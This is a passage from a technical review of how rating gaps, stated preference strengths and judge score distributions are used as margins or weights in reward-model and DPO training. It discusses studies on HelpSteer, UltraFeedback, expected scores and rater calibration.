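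This effect is surprisingly large for two datasets that overlap so much. In the earlier breakdown, about 84% of the pairs with a stated preference also have different ratings, so most of them should appear in both datasets. The remaining pairs could matter a lot, but some of the difference may come from random variation between training runs. Repeating each run with several random seeds would help separate these explanations.

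Neither of the two plain DPO runs used a margin, so their difference must come from the pairs and the winners chosen for them. Even the runs that used the preference strength annotators had stated directly barely differed from the plain run they were compared with, by at most 0.7 points on AlpacaEval and 0.2 on Arena Hard.

Khorasani and colleagues later found a modest benefit with one of two smaller models. They trained both on NVIDIA's next preference dataset, HelpSteer3, using stated strengths of 1, 2 and 3 as margins in DPO. A reward model compared their responses with those of models trained with plain DPO on 800 prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model with margins won 54.8% of the comparisons (95% interval 51.4–58.2%), but the 1-billion-parameter model won only 50.6%. Using the same strengths as soft labels instead gave win rates of 45.8% and 49.1%, respectively. The effect of stated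 strength therefore seems to depend on both the model and the loss.

A developer who wanted to isolate the effect of the derived margin would have to keep the pairs and winners fixed and change only the number in the loss. On HelpSteer2-Preference, they could train one model with no strengths, another with the stated strengths and a third with the helpfulness gaps, perhaps using only the pairs where both methods give the same winner. The published runs either change the pairs, winners and strengths together or drop the stated strengths.

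### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA continued to collect comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes 40,476 pairs of responses from 17 models, covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions chose from the same three strengths of preference in each direction. The team again kept the three closest judgements for each pair and dropped pairs where these differed by more than 2 points.

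The annotators also rated each response's helpfulness, now from 1 to 5, but new guidelines linked these ratings to the preferences. Annotators were to choose "slightly better" for a helpfulness gap of 0 or 1, "better" for a gap of 1 or 2, and "much better" for a gap of 2 or more. This makes the data less suitable for testing whether derived margins match stated preference strength, because a high correlation would partly show that the annotators had followed instructions.

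The dataset also shows that stated preference strengths can depend on who collects them. In the general, science and code sections, preferences clustered around "better" in one direction or the other. In the multilingual section, which a different company annotated, they clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. If training is the reason, one company's "better" may mean the same as another's "slightly better".

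Khorasani and colleagues tested whether stronger preferences in HelpSteer3 were more consistent. They held out one annotator's answer and looked at pairs where the others agreed on the winner. The held-out annotator chose the same winner 96.35% of the time when the others' average preference strength was at most 1.5, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

The filtering alone could produce that pattern. If two annotators both say "better" (2), a third who prefers the other response is at least 3 points away, so the team would have dropped the pair. Among the kept answers, a third annotator can disagree about the winner only when the other two both say "slightly better". The reported counts fit this explanation exactly if each pair has three answers. The 100% therefore doesn't show that strong preferences were unanimous before filtering, and testing that would require the discarded answers.

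NVIDIA also switched from RewardBench to two newer benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, to evaluate its reward models. It did so because the best models already scored above 95% on RewardBench and some tasks contained clues unrelated to quality, such as different formatting for correct and incorrect maths answers.

Citing the results from HelpSteer2-Preference, the team trained its Bradley–Terry reward models with only the scaled loss, using the stated preference strengths as weights. It still used ratings to train other reward models, which write a critique before giving a score and were rewarded for predicting both the helpfulness ratings and the stated preference.

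## Whether rating-derived margins improve training

The clearest way to test derived margins is to train four models on the same pairs, with the same winners, and change only the margin in the loss. The first model uses no margin, the second uses a constant margin equal to the average derived margin, the third uses the derived margins, and the fourth uses the derived margins shuffled across pairs.

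| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Constant against none | Wider reward gaps help in general |
| Shuffled against constant | Uneven margins help, regardless of which pairs get the large ones |
| Derived against shuffled | It matters which pairs get the large margins |

Only the last row tests whether the rating gaps contain useful information. If derived margins beat no margin but not shuffled margins, assigning the same margins to pairs at random would have worked just as well.

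UltraRM used derived margins, but comparing its two versions doesn't isolate their effect. One version was trained on mean attribute scores and the other on overall scores, and changing the score also changes many of the winners. *Llama 2* has a better test, which compares no margin with the small and large sets of margins. The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with clearly different responses, and the larger set helped more. Those pairs also have the largest margins, so the loss may simply have put more weight on them. A run with the margins shuffled across pairs would have tested this. Meta's margins came from annotators' stated strength of preference, so the result is only indirect evidence about margins derived from ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that using the size of a preference has not become standard practice.

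### Comparing one preference with another

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ran three of the four models on UltraFeedback, leaving out the shuffled one. They also tested a new way to get margins, in which a labeler sees two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and decides which is stronger. The two pairs can come from different prompts.

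If A over B is the stronger preference, the reward gap between A and B should be wider than the gap between C and D. Training therefore uses the weaker pair's current reward gap as the margin for the stronger pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \Delta_{\text{weak}}\big).$$

If the model gives the stronger pair a gap of 1.5 and the weaker pair a gap of 0.8, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.7)$, or about 0.40. Each update treats the weaker gap as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. For stability, Chittepu and colleagues also keep the margin between 0 and 10 and calculate it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

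The method follows MACBETH, a decision-analysis technique that builds a numerical scale from comparisons between differences. It needs only the order of those differences, much like Coombs's ordered metric scale.

In the main experiment, however, Chittepu and colleagues inferred which of two preferences was stronger from score differences in the binarized UltraFeedback dataset, instead of asking anyone to judge this directly. The resulting labels contain less information than the derived margins, because they record which of two score gaps is larger but not the size of either. The labels and margins come from the same scores, so if the new method does better, the reason must be how training uses the gaps.

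The comparisons came from two sampling methods. Random sampling picks two preferences at random, so strong preferences are more often the stronger of the two. Iterative sampling matches each preference with weaker ones, so that every preference is the stronger one the same number of times.

### Results on UltraFeedback

Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on about 60,000 pairs, using six random seeds. They used UltraRM to measure how often each model's responses beat those of the model trained without a margin.

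| Training | RewardBench | Win rate (UltraRM) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 75.5 | – | 11.7 |
| Constant margin of 1 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Derived margin | 77.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Derived margin as a weight | 77.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| Compared preferences, random | 78.9 | 62.4 | 14.2 |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 76.7 | 57.8 | 12.3 |

The RewardBench column is the best evidence here for derived margins. Derived margins beat the constant margin by 1.7 points, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 points on each score, while the constant margin scored barely higher than no margin. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, scoring 73.7 with derived margins, 71.4 with the constant margin and 71.6 with no margin. The AlpacaEval difference between derived and constant margins is too small to be much evidence for either.

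The constant margin was 1 regardless of the average derived margin, so the two runs may also differ in average margin size. This could matter a lot in DPO, where the reward is a coefficient $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which a response's probability has grown since training began. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in these runs, widening the reward gap by 1 requires the chosen response's probability to grow by another factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the rejected one's. If the derived margins averaged more than 1, they pushed the model much further from its starting point than the constant margin did.

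The UltraRM win rates are less convincing. UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback's ratings, with the gaps between them as margins, so it may favour models trained with the same gaps. It agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of 512 prompts. The win rates also depended on how long the models were trained. After a second pass through the data, the model with derived margins had a win rate of 56.1%, lower than the models with a constant margin (57.6%) or with the derived margins as weights (59.5%). On RewardBench, the model with derived margins still scored 2.2 points higher than the one with a constant margin, although every score fell.

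With only 5,000 pairs, the RewardBench advantage mostly disappeared, and all the methods scored between 73.1 and 73.8. Derived margins lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs from 62.8% to 61.3%, but they raised the AlpacaEval score from 7.7 to 10.4, compared with 8.4 for the constant margin. Derived margins therefore seem to offer a real benefit that varies with the test and the amount of data.

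### Whether the strength labels mattered

In the 5,000-pair experiment, GPT-4.1-mini decided which preferences were stronger. The model trained on its judgments won 62.2% of comparisons under UltraRM, while the model trained on derived margins won 56.9%. The two models' AlpacaEval scores (11.1 and 10.4) were too close to show which was better. This suggests an AI judge can usefully compare the strength of preferences, but Chittepu and colleagues did not have human labelers make these comparisons.

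Some of the method's advantage may come from extra training. By default, it made two training examples from each original pair. In a test with 7,500 pairs, the random version won 57% of comparisons with one example per pair, less than the 60% for derived margins, and 77% with four. The paper's claimed 17-point advantage is the difference between this 77% and the 60% for a derived-margin model that saw each pair once. Chittepu and colleagues gave the other methods a second pass over the full dataset, which didn't close the gap, but they didn't give them a second pass in the 7,500-pair test.

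They also corrupted some of the strength labels, which is the closest they came to a shuffled control. When they randomly flipped up to half of the labels, the win rate of the random version fell. In another test, they kept each label correct with probability $\sigma(d/\tau)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two preferences' score gaps and $\tau$ sets the amount of noise. As $\tau$ rose from 1 to 16, the win rate went from 56% to 59%.

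The paper takes this as evidence that the method tolerates realistic noise. But on a scale from 1 to 10, two gaps can differ by at most 9, so at $\tau = 16$ even the clearest label would be correct only 64% of the time, and most labels would be close to random. This test therefore suggests that knowing which preference is stronger hardly matters, although the other test suggests that it helps.

The paper's theoretical argument doesn't settle this either. For a linear reward model, Chittepu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error rate that includes a term proportional to

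$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{m_i^2}},$$

where $m_i$ is the margin of pair $i$. This term shrinks as margins grow, but shuffling the margins leaves it unchanged. Accurate margins can improve the limit only through the training loss, which is lower when the large margins fall on pairs that the model can easily separate.

### Weights from quality levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derived margins from a much coarser scale. Six experts labelled role-play responses as good, normal or bad, and the researchers kept a label only if at least two experts agreed. A pair got a margin of 1 if both responses had the same label, 3 if they were one level apart, and 10 if one was good and the other bad. The scaled loss used these margins as weights.

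The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without these weights. They tested it on 500 questions with five to ten responses each.

| Training data and loss | Pair accuracy | Top-scored response is good | Bottom-scored response is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, plain | 70.4 | 48.6 | 83.6 |
| Role-play, weighted | 71.0 | 49.3 | 84.2 |
| Role-play and general, plain | 73.8 | 51.2 | 86.0 |
| Role-play and general, weighted | 75.3 | 53.4 | 87.2 |

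The weights helped slightly on every measure. A share near 50% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, though the comparison is somewhat more precise because both models answered the same questions. The last two measures also reward separating good responses from bad ones, which is what the weight of 10 emphasizes.

The larger gains with mixed data may have another cause. The general pairs had no quality labels, and if they all had a weight of 1, the weighting also shifted training toward role-play, the subject of the test. The study didn't include a run with shuffled weights, which could have controlled for the spread of the weights among the role-play pairs. Changing the type of model helped about as much as the weights did. A model that predicted a probability for each score from 1 to 9, without using the quality labels, averaged 64.3 on role-play data and 68.1 on mixed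 data, compared with 64.2 and 67.9 for the weighted model.

An older approach turns the gap between ratings into a soft label. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed giving each pair its own target probability in DPO, and reported better reward models and language models. But more recently, Khorasani and colleagues found that soft labels based on stated preference strength did worse than plain DPO on HelpSteer3. Chittepu and colleagues describe alternatives to DPO that build a margin into the objective. IPO and SLiC use one fixed margin for all pairs, while ODPO takes each pair's margin from a reward model.

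### Strength or confidence in the winner

Derived margins could beat shuffled ones without measuring strength of preference. Pairs with wider rating gaps are also more likely to be labeled correctly, and a model should learn more from reliable labels.

Suppose people always prefer concise answers, and always equally strongly. A dataset has 100 pairs with a rating gap of 1, of which 55 favour the concise answer, and 100 pairs with a gap of 3, of which 95 do. Under the plain loss, 150 of the 200 labels (75%) point the right way, so the best-fitting reward gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Weighting each pair by its rating gap raises the correct share to

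$$\frac{55 \times 1 + 95 \times 3}{100 \times 1 + 100 \times 3} = 85\%,$$

and the reward gap to about 1.73. Shuffled weights would bring the correct share back to about 75%. The derived weights therefore help, even though every preference in the example is equally strong. The margin loss has a similar effect, since its slope is also steeper for larger margins.

Wrong winners are probably common enough for this to matter. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored pairs from five public datasets with a separate reward model. In UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the response it scored higher was the labelled winner in only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model can be wrong too, but if half of the mismatches are labelling errors, 10–15% of the pairs have the wrong winner.

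*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such an error from UltraFeedback. A question asked for a short answer naming the singer of a song in the film *Overboard*. The correct response, "LaVern Baker", scored 2.75, while a response that named Cher and then went on to an unrelated question scored 3.25. A preference pair derived from these scores would train the model to prefer the wrong answer, with a margin of 0.5.

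A developer could separate strength from confidence by comparing derived margins with shuffled ones, using only pairs whose winner several people had confirmed in direct comparisons. Nearly all the winners would then be right, so any remaining advantage of the derived margins would more plausibly come from strength. HelpSteer2-Preference already contains suitable pairs.

If the rating gap mainly shows which winners are reliable, using it as a weight or a soft label makes sense. Adding it as a margin inside the log-sigmoid is harder to justify in that case, because that widens the reward gap on reliable pairs even when people have only a slight preference.

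### Choosing pairs by reward-model gaps

Developers can also use gaps to choose which pairs to train on, without putting a margin in the loss. Many studies of this approach use gaps between a reward model's scores, which are finer-grained than rating gaps and depend on what the model has learned. Their results may not apply to ratings.

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) found a correlation of 0.43 between a dataset's average gap in reward-model score between paired responses and how much a model improved on AlpacaEval after DPO. Improvement also tended to be larger when the paired responses were more alike. It had a correlation of −0.51 with the number of edits between them and −0.55 with the difference in their probability under the starting model. Dividing the reward gap by these two distances, after some rescaling, raised the correlation to 0.59. The rationale is that similar responses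 with a wide reward gap give the model fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

Part of the effect of the gap came from choosing the right winner. Huang and Goyal paired responses from Gemma-2-9B with responses from Mistral-7B and labelled the pairs either with a reward model, which preferred Gemma about 70% of the time, or by always choosing Gemma. A small Llama model that started at 14.2 on AlpacaEval rose to 20.0 with the reward model's labels and fell to 10.3 when Gemma was always chosen. Both sets of labels used the same responses, so the sizes of the gaps were the same, and always choosing Gemma halved the average gap only because the pairs with reversed labels counted as negative. It may also have taught the model Gemma's style, such as its use of emojis.

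Training on pairs with very wide gaps can cause overfitting. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated preference strength with several reward models and trained on the strongest 10% of pairs. The training loss fell quickly, but the loss on held-out pairs rose. Combining soft labels with margins worked particularly well on these strongest pairs.

Djuhera and colleagues mainly used the direction of the reward-model gap, removing pairs in which the rejected response scored higher. They also filtered by prompt quality, task and the chosen response's reward. Their final mixture was 30% smaller than the best original dataset, yet raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over 14 benchmarks from 54.0 to 56.0. They found that no single filter was enough, so the direction check alone can't explain the gain.

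### Choosing prompts by the spread of ratings

Lee and colleagues tested data selection using UltraFeedback's own GPT-4 ratings. For each prompt, they calculated the average and spread of the four responses' scores. They put the third of prompts with the widest spread in one group and divided the rest by average score. They trained LLaMA-3-8B on each group with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model.

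| Training prompts | MT-Bench win rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33.1 | 4.9 |
| Widest spread | 31.3 | 5.0 |
| Narrow spread, low average | 30.6 | 4.4 |
| Narrow spread, high average | 48.4 | 16.3 |
| All prompts | 47.5 | 17.5 |

Prompts with widely spread ratings were no better than randomly chosen ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that these preferences were too obvious to teach the model much. In a version of the experiment that scored responses by their similarity to a GPT-4o answer, the model ranked most pairs with widely spread scores correctly from the start.

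A narrow spread alone isn't enough either. With the similarity scores, training on the third of prompts with the narrowest spread gave 6.3 on AlpacaEval, and selecting only by high average gave 4.8, while combining the two criteria gave 25.2. These differences are suspiciously large, since the high-average group probably shares many prompts with the combined group. The differences were smaller when DPO was used with the same scores. The prompts with the widest spread gave 8.6, random prompts gave 13.5 and the combined group gave 17.7. A repeat with three seeds gave similar results.

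Spread and quality are also hard to separate on a scale with a maximum, because four responses can average 5 out of 5 only if they all score 5. Prompts with a narrow spread and a low average did about as badly as those with a wide spread, which suggests that the quality of the responses mattered more than the gaps between them. If so, weighting pairs by their derived margins could hurt training on data like this, because it would give the least weight to the high-scoring, closely matched responses that trained the best models.

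## Ways to get better margins from absolute ratings

A rating gap can help training only if the ratings behind it are accurate, whether the gap reflects strength of preference or confidence in the winner. Coarse AI scores are the easiest fault to fix. A developer can replace the judge's most probable score with its expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their token probabilities, as Melikidze and colleagues did in ActiveUltraFeedback.

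Suppose a judge rates two responses from 1 to 5 and assigns these probabilities:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.7 |
| Response B | 5% | 60% | 35% | 4 | 4.3 |

Both responses receive a 4, so the usual margin is 0. Their expected scores are 3.7 for A and 4.3 for B, which gives a margin of 0.6 in favour of B. Expected scores also remove sampling noise. If the judge sampled each rating from its score probabilities, the average of many ratings would approach the expected score, which can be computed from one call.

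### How much expected scores help

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, counting a tie as half right. The expected value was more accurate than the most probable answer in 92 of 120 cases. These are the RewardBench results for two judges that scored each response separately from 1 to 9, without explaining the score first:

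| Judge | Accuracy, most probable score | Accuracy, expected score | Pairs tied on most probable score | Expected score's accuracy on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Getting 72% of GPT-4o's ties right instead of 50% accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points that expected scores added to its accuracy. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points. Expected scores therefore helped almost entirely by breaking ties. In ActiveUltraFeedback, however, they seem to have broken most ties incorrectly, so the gain depends on the judge and the data.

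Lengthening the scale to 1–99 didn't make either judge more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 81.7%, and its most probable scores tied slightly more often (20%). Llama's tie rate fell to 24%.

As in ActiveUltraFeedback, the benefit shrank when the judge explained its reasoning before scoring. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from 10% of the scale's range to 4%. Leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of expected scores by an average of 6.5 points across the four judges, but raised the accuracy of the most probable scores by only 1.4 points. None of these tests trained a model on the resulting preferences.

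Expected scores still assume equal steps between ratings. If we relabel 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, the margin between A and B rises from 0.6 to 1.8. Relabelling can even change the winner, as it can with averaged attribute scores. We can avoid this by using the probability that a score drawn at random for B is higher than one drawn for A. B is higher 54% of the time, A is higher 6% of the time, and they tie 40% of the time. Splitting the ties equally gives B 74%, however we space the ratings. A developer could use the 74% as a soft label, although it describes the judge's uncertainty, which may differ from the share of people who prefer B. In the same study, this kind of measure was about as accurate as the expected score (87.8% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama).

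### Conflicts between scores and comparisons

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used expected scores to make a judge's ratings agree better with its own direct comparisons. Their method asks for a score on a 100-point scale, takes the expected value, and converts it back to the original five-point scale. They measure disagreement with the conflict ratio, which is the share of pairs where the higher-scored response loses or ties the comparison, or where the scores tie but the comparison names a winner.

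| Judge | Conflict ratio, whole-number scores | Conflict ratio, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |

Either change on its own seems to bring much of the benefit. Llama 70B's conflict ratio was 17.1% with expected scores on the five-point scale and 17.9% with the finer scale alone. Conflicts were much more common when judges scored factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, as UltraFeedback does. Llama 70B's ratio on that test fell from 52.2% to 41.5%.

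The conflict ratio would also fall if a developer broke ties by flipping a coin. Suppose scores tie in 20% of pairs and the comparisons have a winner in each of those pairs, so all of them count as conflicts. Random tie-breaking would make half of them agree and lower the ratio by 10 percentage points. A better sign of accuracy is how often the new score was closer than the old one to a human-checked reference score. On the five-point scale, this happened 45–57% of the time, depending on the judge, so the improvement in accuracy was much less clear than the fall in conflicts.

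The published formula also shrinks margins, because it applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves before normalizing them. On a five-point scale, a judge that put all its probability on 5 would give an expected score of 3.51, and one that put it all on 1 would give 2.49, so a gap of 4 would shrink to about 1. The order of the responses would mostly stay the same, and the conflict ratio depends only on order, but anyone who wants margins should divide each probability by the total for all the scores instead.

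Wang, Song and colleagues also trained two models with DPO on preferences derived from each kind of score. Using expected scores raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 20.9% to 24.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 15.1% to 18.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. After a correction for response length, the gains were only 1.4 and 1.7 points, about the size of the standard error on 805 prompts. These runs test the derived preferences and provide little evidence about margins.

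### Scores from a judge's internal information

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested twelve judges on the chosen and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts, with each judge rating every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Even for the most consistent judges, at least one rating in five differed from the most common one, and for the least consistent, more than half did. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained as a judge, gave even rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8.

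Ties were common as a result. These are the figures for Llama 70B, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference:

| Scale | Preferred response scores higher | Tie | Preferred response scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The longer scale cut ties by 15 points, and about 11 of those points went to the preferred response.

The study then tried three ways to get a finer score from the same judges. One was the expected score. Another asked whether the response was good and used the probability of the answer "yes". The third was a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations at the point where it is about to give a rating. The researchers trained the probes on pairs of better and worse responses. Average accuracy over ten sets of preference pairs, with ties in the ordinary ratings broken at random, was:

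| Judge | Ordinary 1–10 rating | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | failed | failed | 73% |

Expected scores helped three of the judges but badly hurt Qwen3 14B, whose token probabilities evidently didn't match its ratings. Prometheus, another specialized judge, couldn't follow the new prompts. The probes recovered useful scores from both models, but they need training data, and results varied considerably between training runs. They also transferred unevenly. On UltraFeedback pairs, Phi-4's probe was right 68% of the time, compared with 82% for its expected scores and 76% for its ordinary ratings.

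With the expected scores, Llama and Selene also ranked longer lists better, but Qwen ranked them worse. When the judges scored 22 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ordering rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene, but fell from 0.40 to −0.15 for Qwen.

A score can order responses well and still be poor for margins. Most "yes" probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so a pair on opposite sides of the middle would get a huge margin and most other pairs almost none. Phi-4's expected scores and ordinary ratings both had an average correlation of 0.59 with reference ratings, compared with 0.52 for its "yes" probabilities and 0.46 for its probe scores. The paper argues that developers can fix the crowding by rescaling the new scores. That seems too optimistic, because multiplying every score by a constant can't restore differences that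 a judge has compressed more at the top of the scale than in the middle.

### Averaging repeated ratings

Expected scores remove only the randomness in picking the final number. A judge that reasons first can reach a different conclusion on each run, and human ratings vary too, so reducing this noise takes several ratings per response.

The return diminishes once shared bias dominates. Suppose each rating has a random error of 0.6 points and the judge always adds 0.5 points to the longer response. If $k$ is the number of ratings per response, the typical (root-mean-square) error in a margin between a long and a short response is

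$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + \frac{2 \times 0.6^2}{k}}.$$

| Ratings per response | Typical error in the margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.52 |

Going from one rating to three removes more error than going from three to thirty. Beyond three, the money is better spent on different judges, whose biases may partly cancel. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the score probabilities of several judges and varies each judge's weight from one response to the next. Across 16 combinations of judges and datasets, this raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.039 over the best single judge, with improvements in 12 of the 16. The best score range also varied with the judge and dataset, so no single range is a safe default.

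### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

When different people rate the two responses in a pair, their leniency ends up in the margin. The common remedy is to standardize each rater's scores:

$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{rater's average}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}.$$

Normalizing ratings can give a strict rater's 3 and a lenient rater's 4 the same value. In *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018), several raters judged how ready drivers were to take control. Normalization considerably improved agreement on exact scores and left agreement on relative scores unchanged, as expected if normalization removes only differences in leniency.

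But a high average may mean that a rater saw better responses. Suppose one rater scores answers from strong models 4, 5, 4 and 5, and an equally strict rater scores answers from weak models 1, 2, 1 and 2. Standardizing each rater's scores gives the first rater's 5 and the second rater's 2 the same value, so a real gap of 3 becomes 0.

Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives an example from machine translation, where annotators score from 0 to 100. A translation with a score of 50 gets a standardized score of 0.39 if the annotator's other scores are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100. Her simulations on real competition data show that including very good or very bad systems can change how the others rank.

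A dataset builder can separate raters' leniency from the quality of the responses only if the raters score some of the same responses. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that annotators who scored the same translations used the scale very differently. A dataset builder can have every rater score the same 20 responses and calculate the correction for leniency from those alone. If each rating has a random error of 0.7 points, the estimated difference in leniency between two raters has a standard error of about 0.22 points, so 20 shared responses would be enough to detect a difference of half a point but not a tenth of a point.

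The correction may also need to differ by attribute. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.8-Flash was more generous than Qwen 3.8-27B on one measure and stricter on another. A strict rater isn't necessarily biased, either. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) points out that standardizing ratings assumes all raters deserve equal trust, but experts who mark more translation errors may be catching errors that others miss.

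Standardizing each rater's scores does little when one rater scored both responses. The rater's average cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and dividing by the standard deviation only rescales all of that rater's margins. GPT-4 gave every rating in UltraFeedback, so standardizing would multiply all the margins on a given scale by the same number.

### Estimating the spacing of the scale

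Unequal steps need a model of how raters turn quality into ratings. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* recommends the ordered probit for this, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting such models in the statistical language R. The graded response model is a close relative. It gives each response a latent quality $\theta$ and each rater a set of cut points $\beta_k$, and assumes that

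$$P(\text{rating} \ge k) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how sharply the rater's scores respond to quality. An ordered probit replaces $\sigma$ with the cumulative normal distribution. Fitting the model means finding the qualities and cut points that best explain all the ratings together. The margin is then the difference between two estimated qualities.

In the simplest case, one judge rates each response once, and the model assumes that the judge's impressions of quality follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of responses get a 1, the first cut point must be at −1.28, because 10% of a normal distribution lies below that value. The other cut points follow in the same way:

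| Rating | Share of responses | Cut point above it | Average latent quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −1.28 | −1.75 |
| 2 | 10% | −0.84 | −1.04 |
| 3 | 10% | −0.52 | −0.68 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 40% | none | 0.97 |

Ratings of 5 and 4 differ by one point, as do ratings of 3 and 2. On the latent scale, the first gap is about 1.1 and the second is less than 0.4, so the first margin is about three times the second.

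These numbers depend heavily on the assumed normal distribution. If the 40% of responses with a 5 were all about equally good, the model would produce a falsely wide gap between 4 and 5. Collecting several ratings per response provides better evidence of the spacing. For example, if raters often split between a 2 and a 3 but rarely between a 4 and a 5, then 2 and 3 are probably closer together. *ReasonEdit* (2026) uses a related shortcut, converting each annotator's ratings to percentiles and then to positions on a normal curve. This corrects for both leniency and spacing, but it would also erase real differences when annotators see responses of different quality.

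*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) models the odds of moving up one rating as depending on the quality of the text, the strictness of the rater, the difficulty of scoring well on the attribute, and which step it is. This model would suit datasets with several attribute scores. However, it gives all raters in a group the same spacing between steps, so it can't represent a group in which one rater saves 5 for flawless answers and another gives it freely.

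In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) used a graded response model to combine five AI judges without human labels. Compared with the plain average, it raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.521 to 0.556 for summaries and from 0.672 to 0.705 for dialogue. But Ahn had deliberately picked judges of uneven quality. With random groups of five judges and sets of 50 items, the gains were only 0.008 and 0.003. The model estimates each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others, so it could give extra weight to judges that share a bias. Ahn tested only how well the combined scores ranked responses, so we don't know whether the distances between scores were also more accurate.

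No model of this kind can separate two responses that received identical ratings from the same raters.

### Calibrating ratings with direct comparisons

A small set of direct comparisons can fix the spacing without assuming a normal distribution. The developer samples pairs for each combination of ratings, has people compare them in both orders, and gives each rating a value $v$ such that the probability of preferring a response rated $a$ to one rated $b$ is $\sigma(v_a - v_b)$. This is a Bradley–Terry model with one value per rating instead of one per response, so a five-point scale needs only four numbers. Suppose the comparisons give:

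| Ratings compared | Higher-rated response wins | Margin in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 4 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 4 against 3 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 3 against 2 | 65% | 0.62 |

The margin between 3 and 4 is more than three times the margin between 4 and 5. Adding the first two margins gives 1.79 for a 5 against a 3, which predicts that the 5 will win 86% of the time. Comparing some of those pairs directly would test the model. With 100 independent comparisons per row, each margin has a standard error of 0.20 to 0.25.

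Margins calibrated this way are in units of reward, so the developer doesn't have to choose a conversion factor for the margin loss or soft labels. They also shrink when ratings are noisy, because unreliable ratings bring the winning shares closer to 50%. A logistic regression could also include the difference in length between the two responses. If people tend to prefer the shorter of two equally rated responses, the judge overrates longer responses, and the fitted length term corrects the margin.

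These margins measure how consistently comparers prefer a response, so a developer who wants to know how strongly they prefer it could ask them to use graded labels such as "slightly better" and "better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on such labels and learns the cut points between them from the data, so developers don't have to code the labels as numbers such as 1 and 2.

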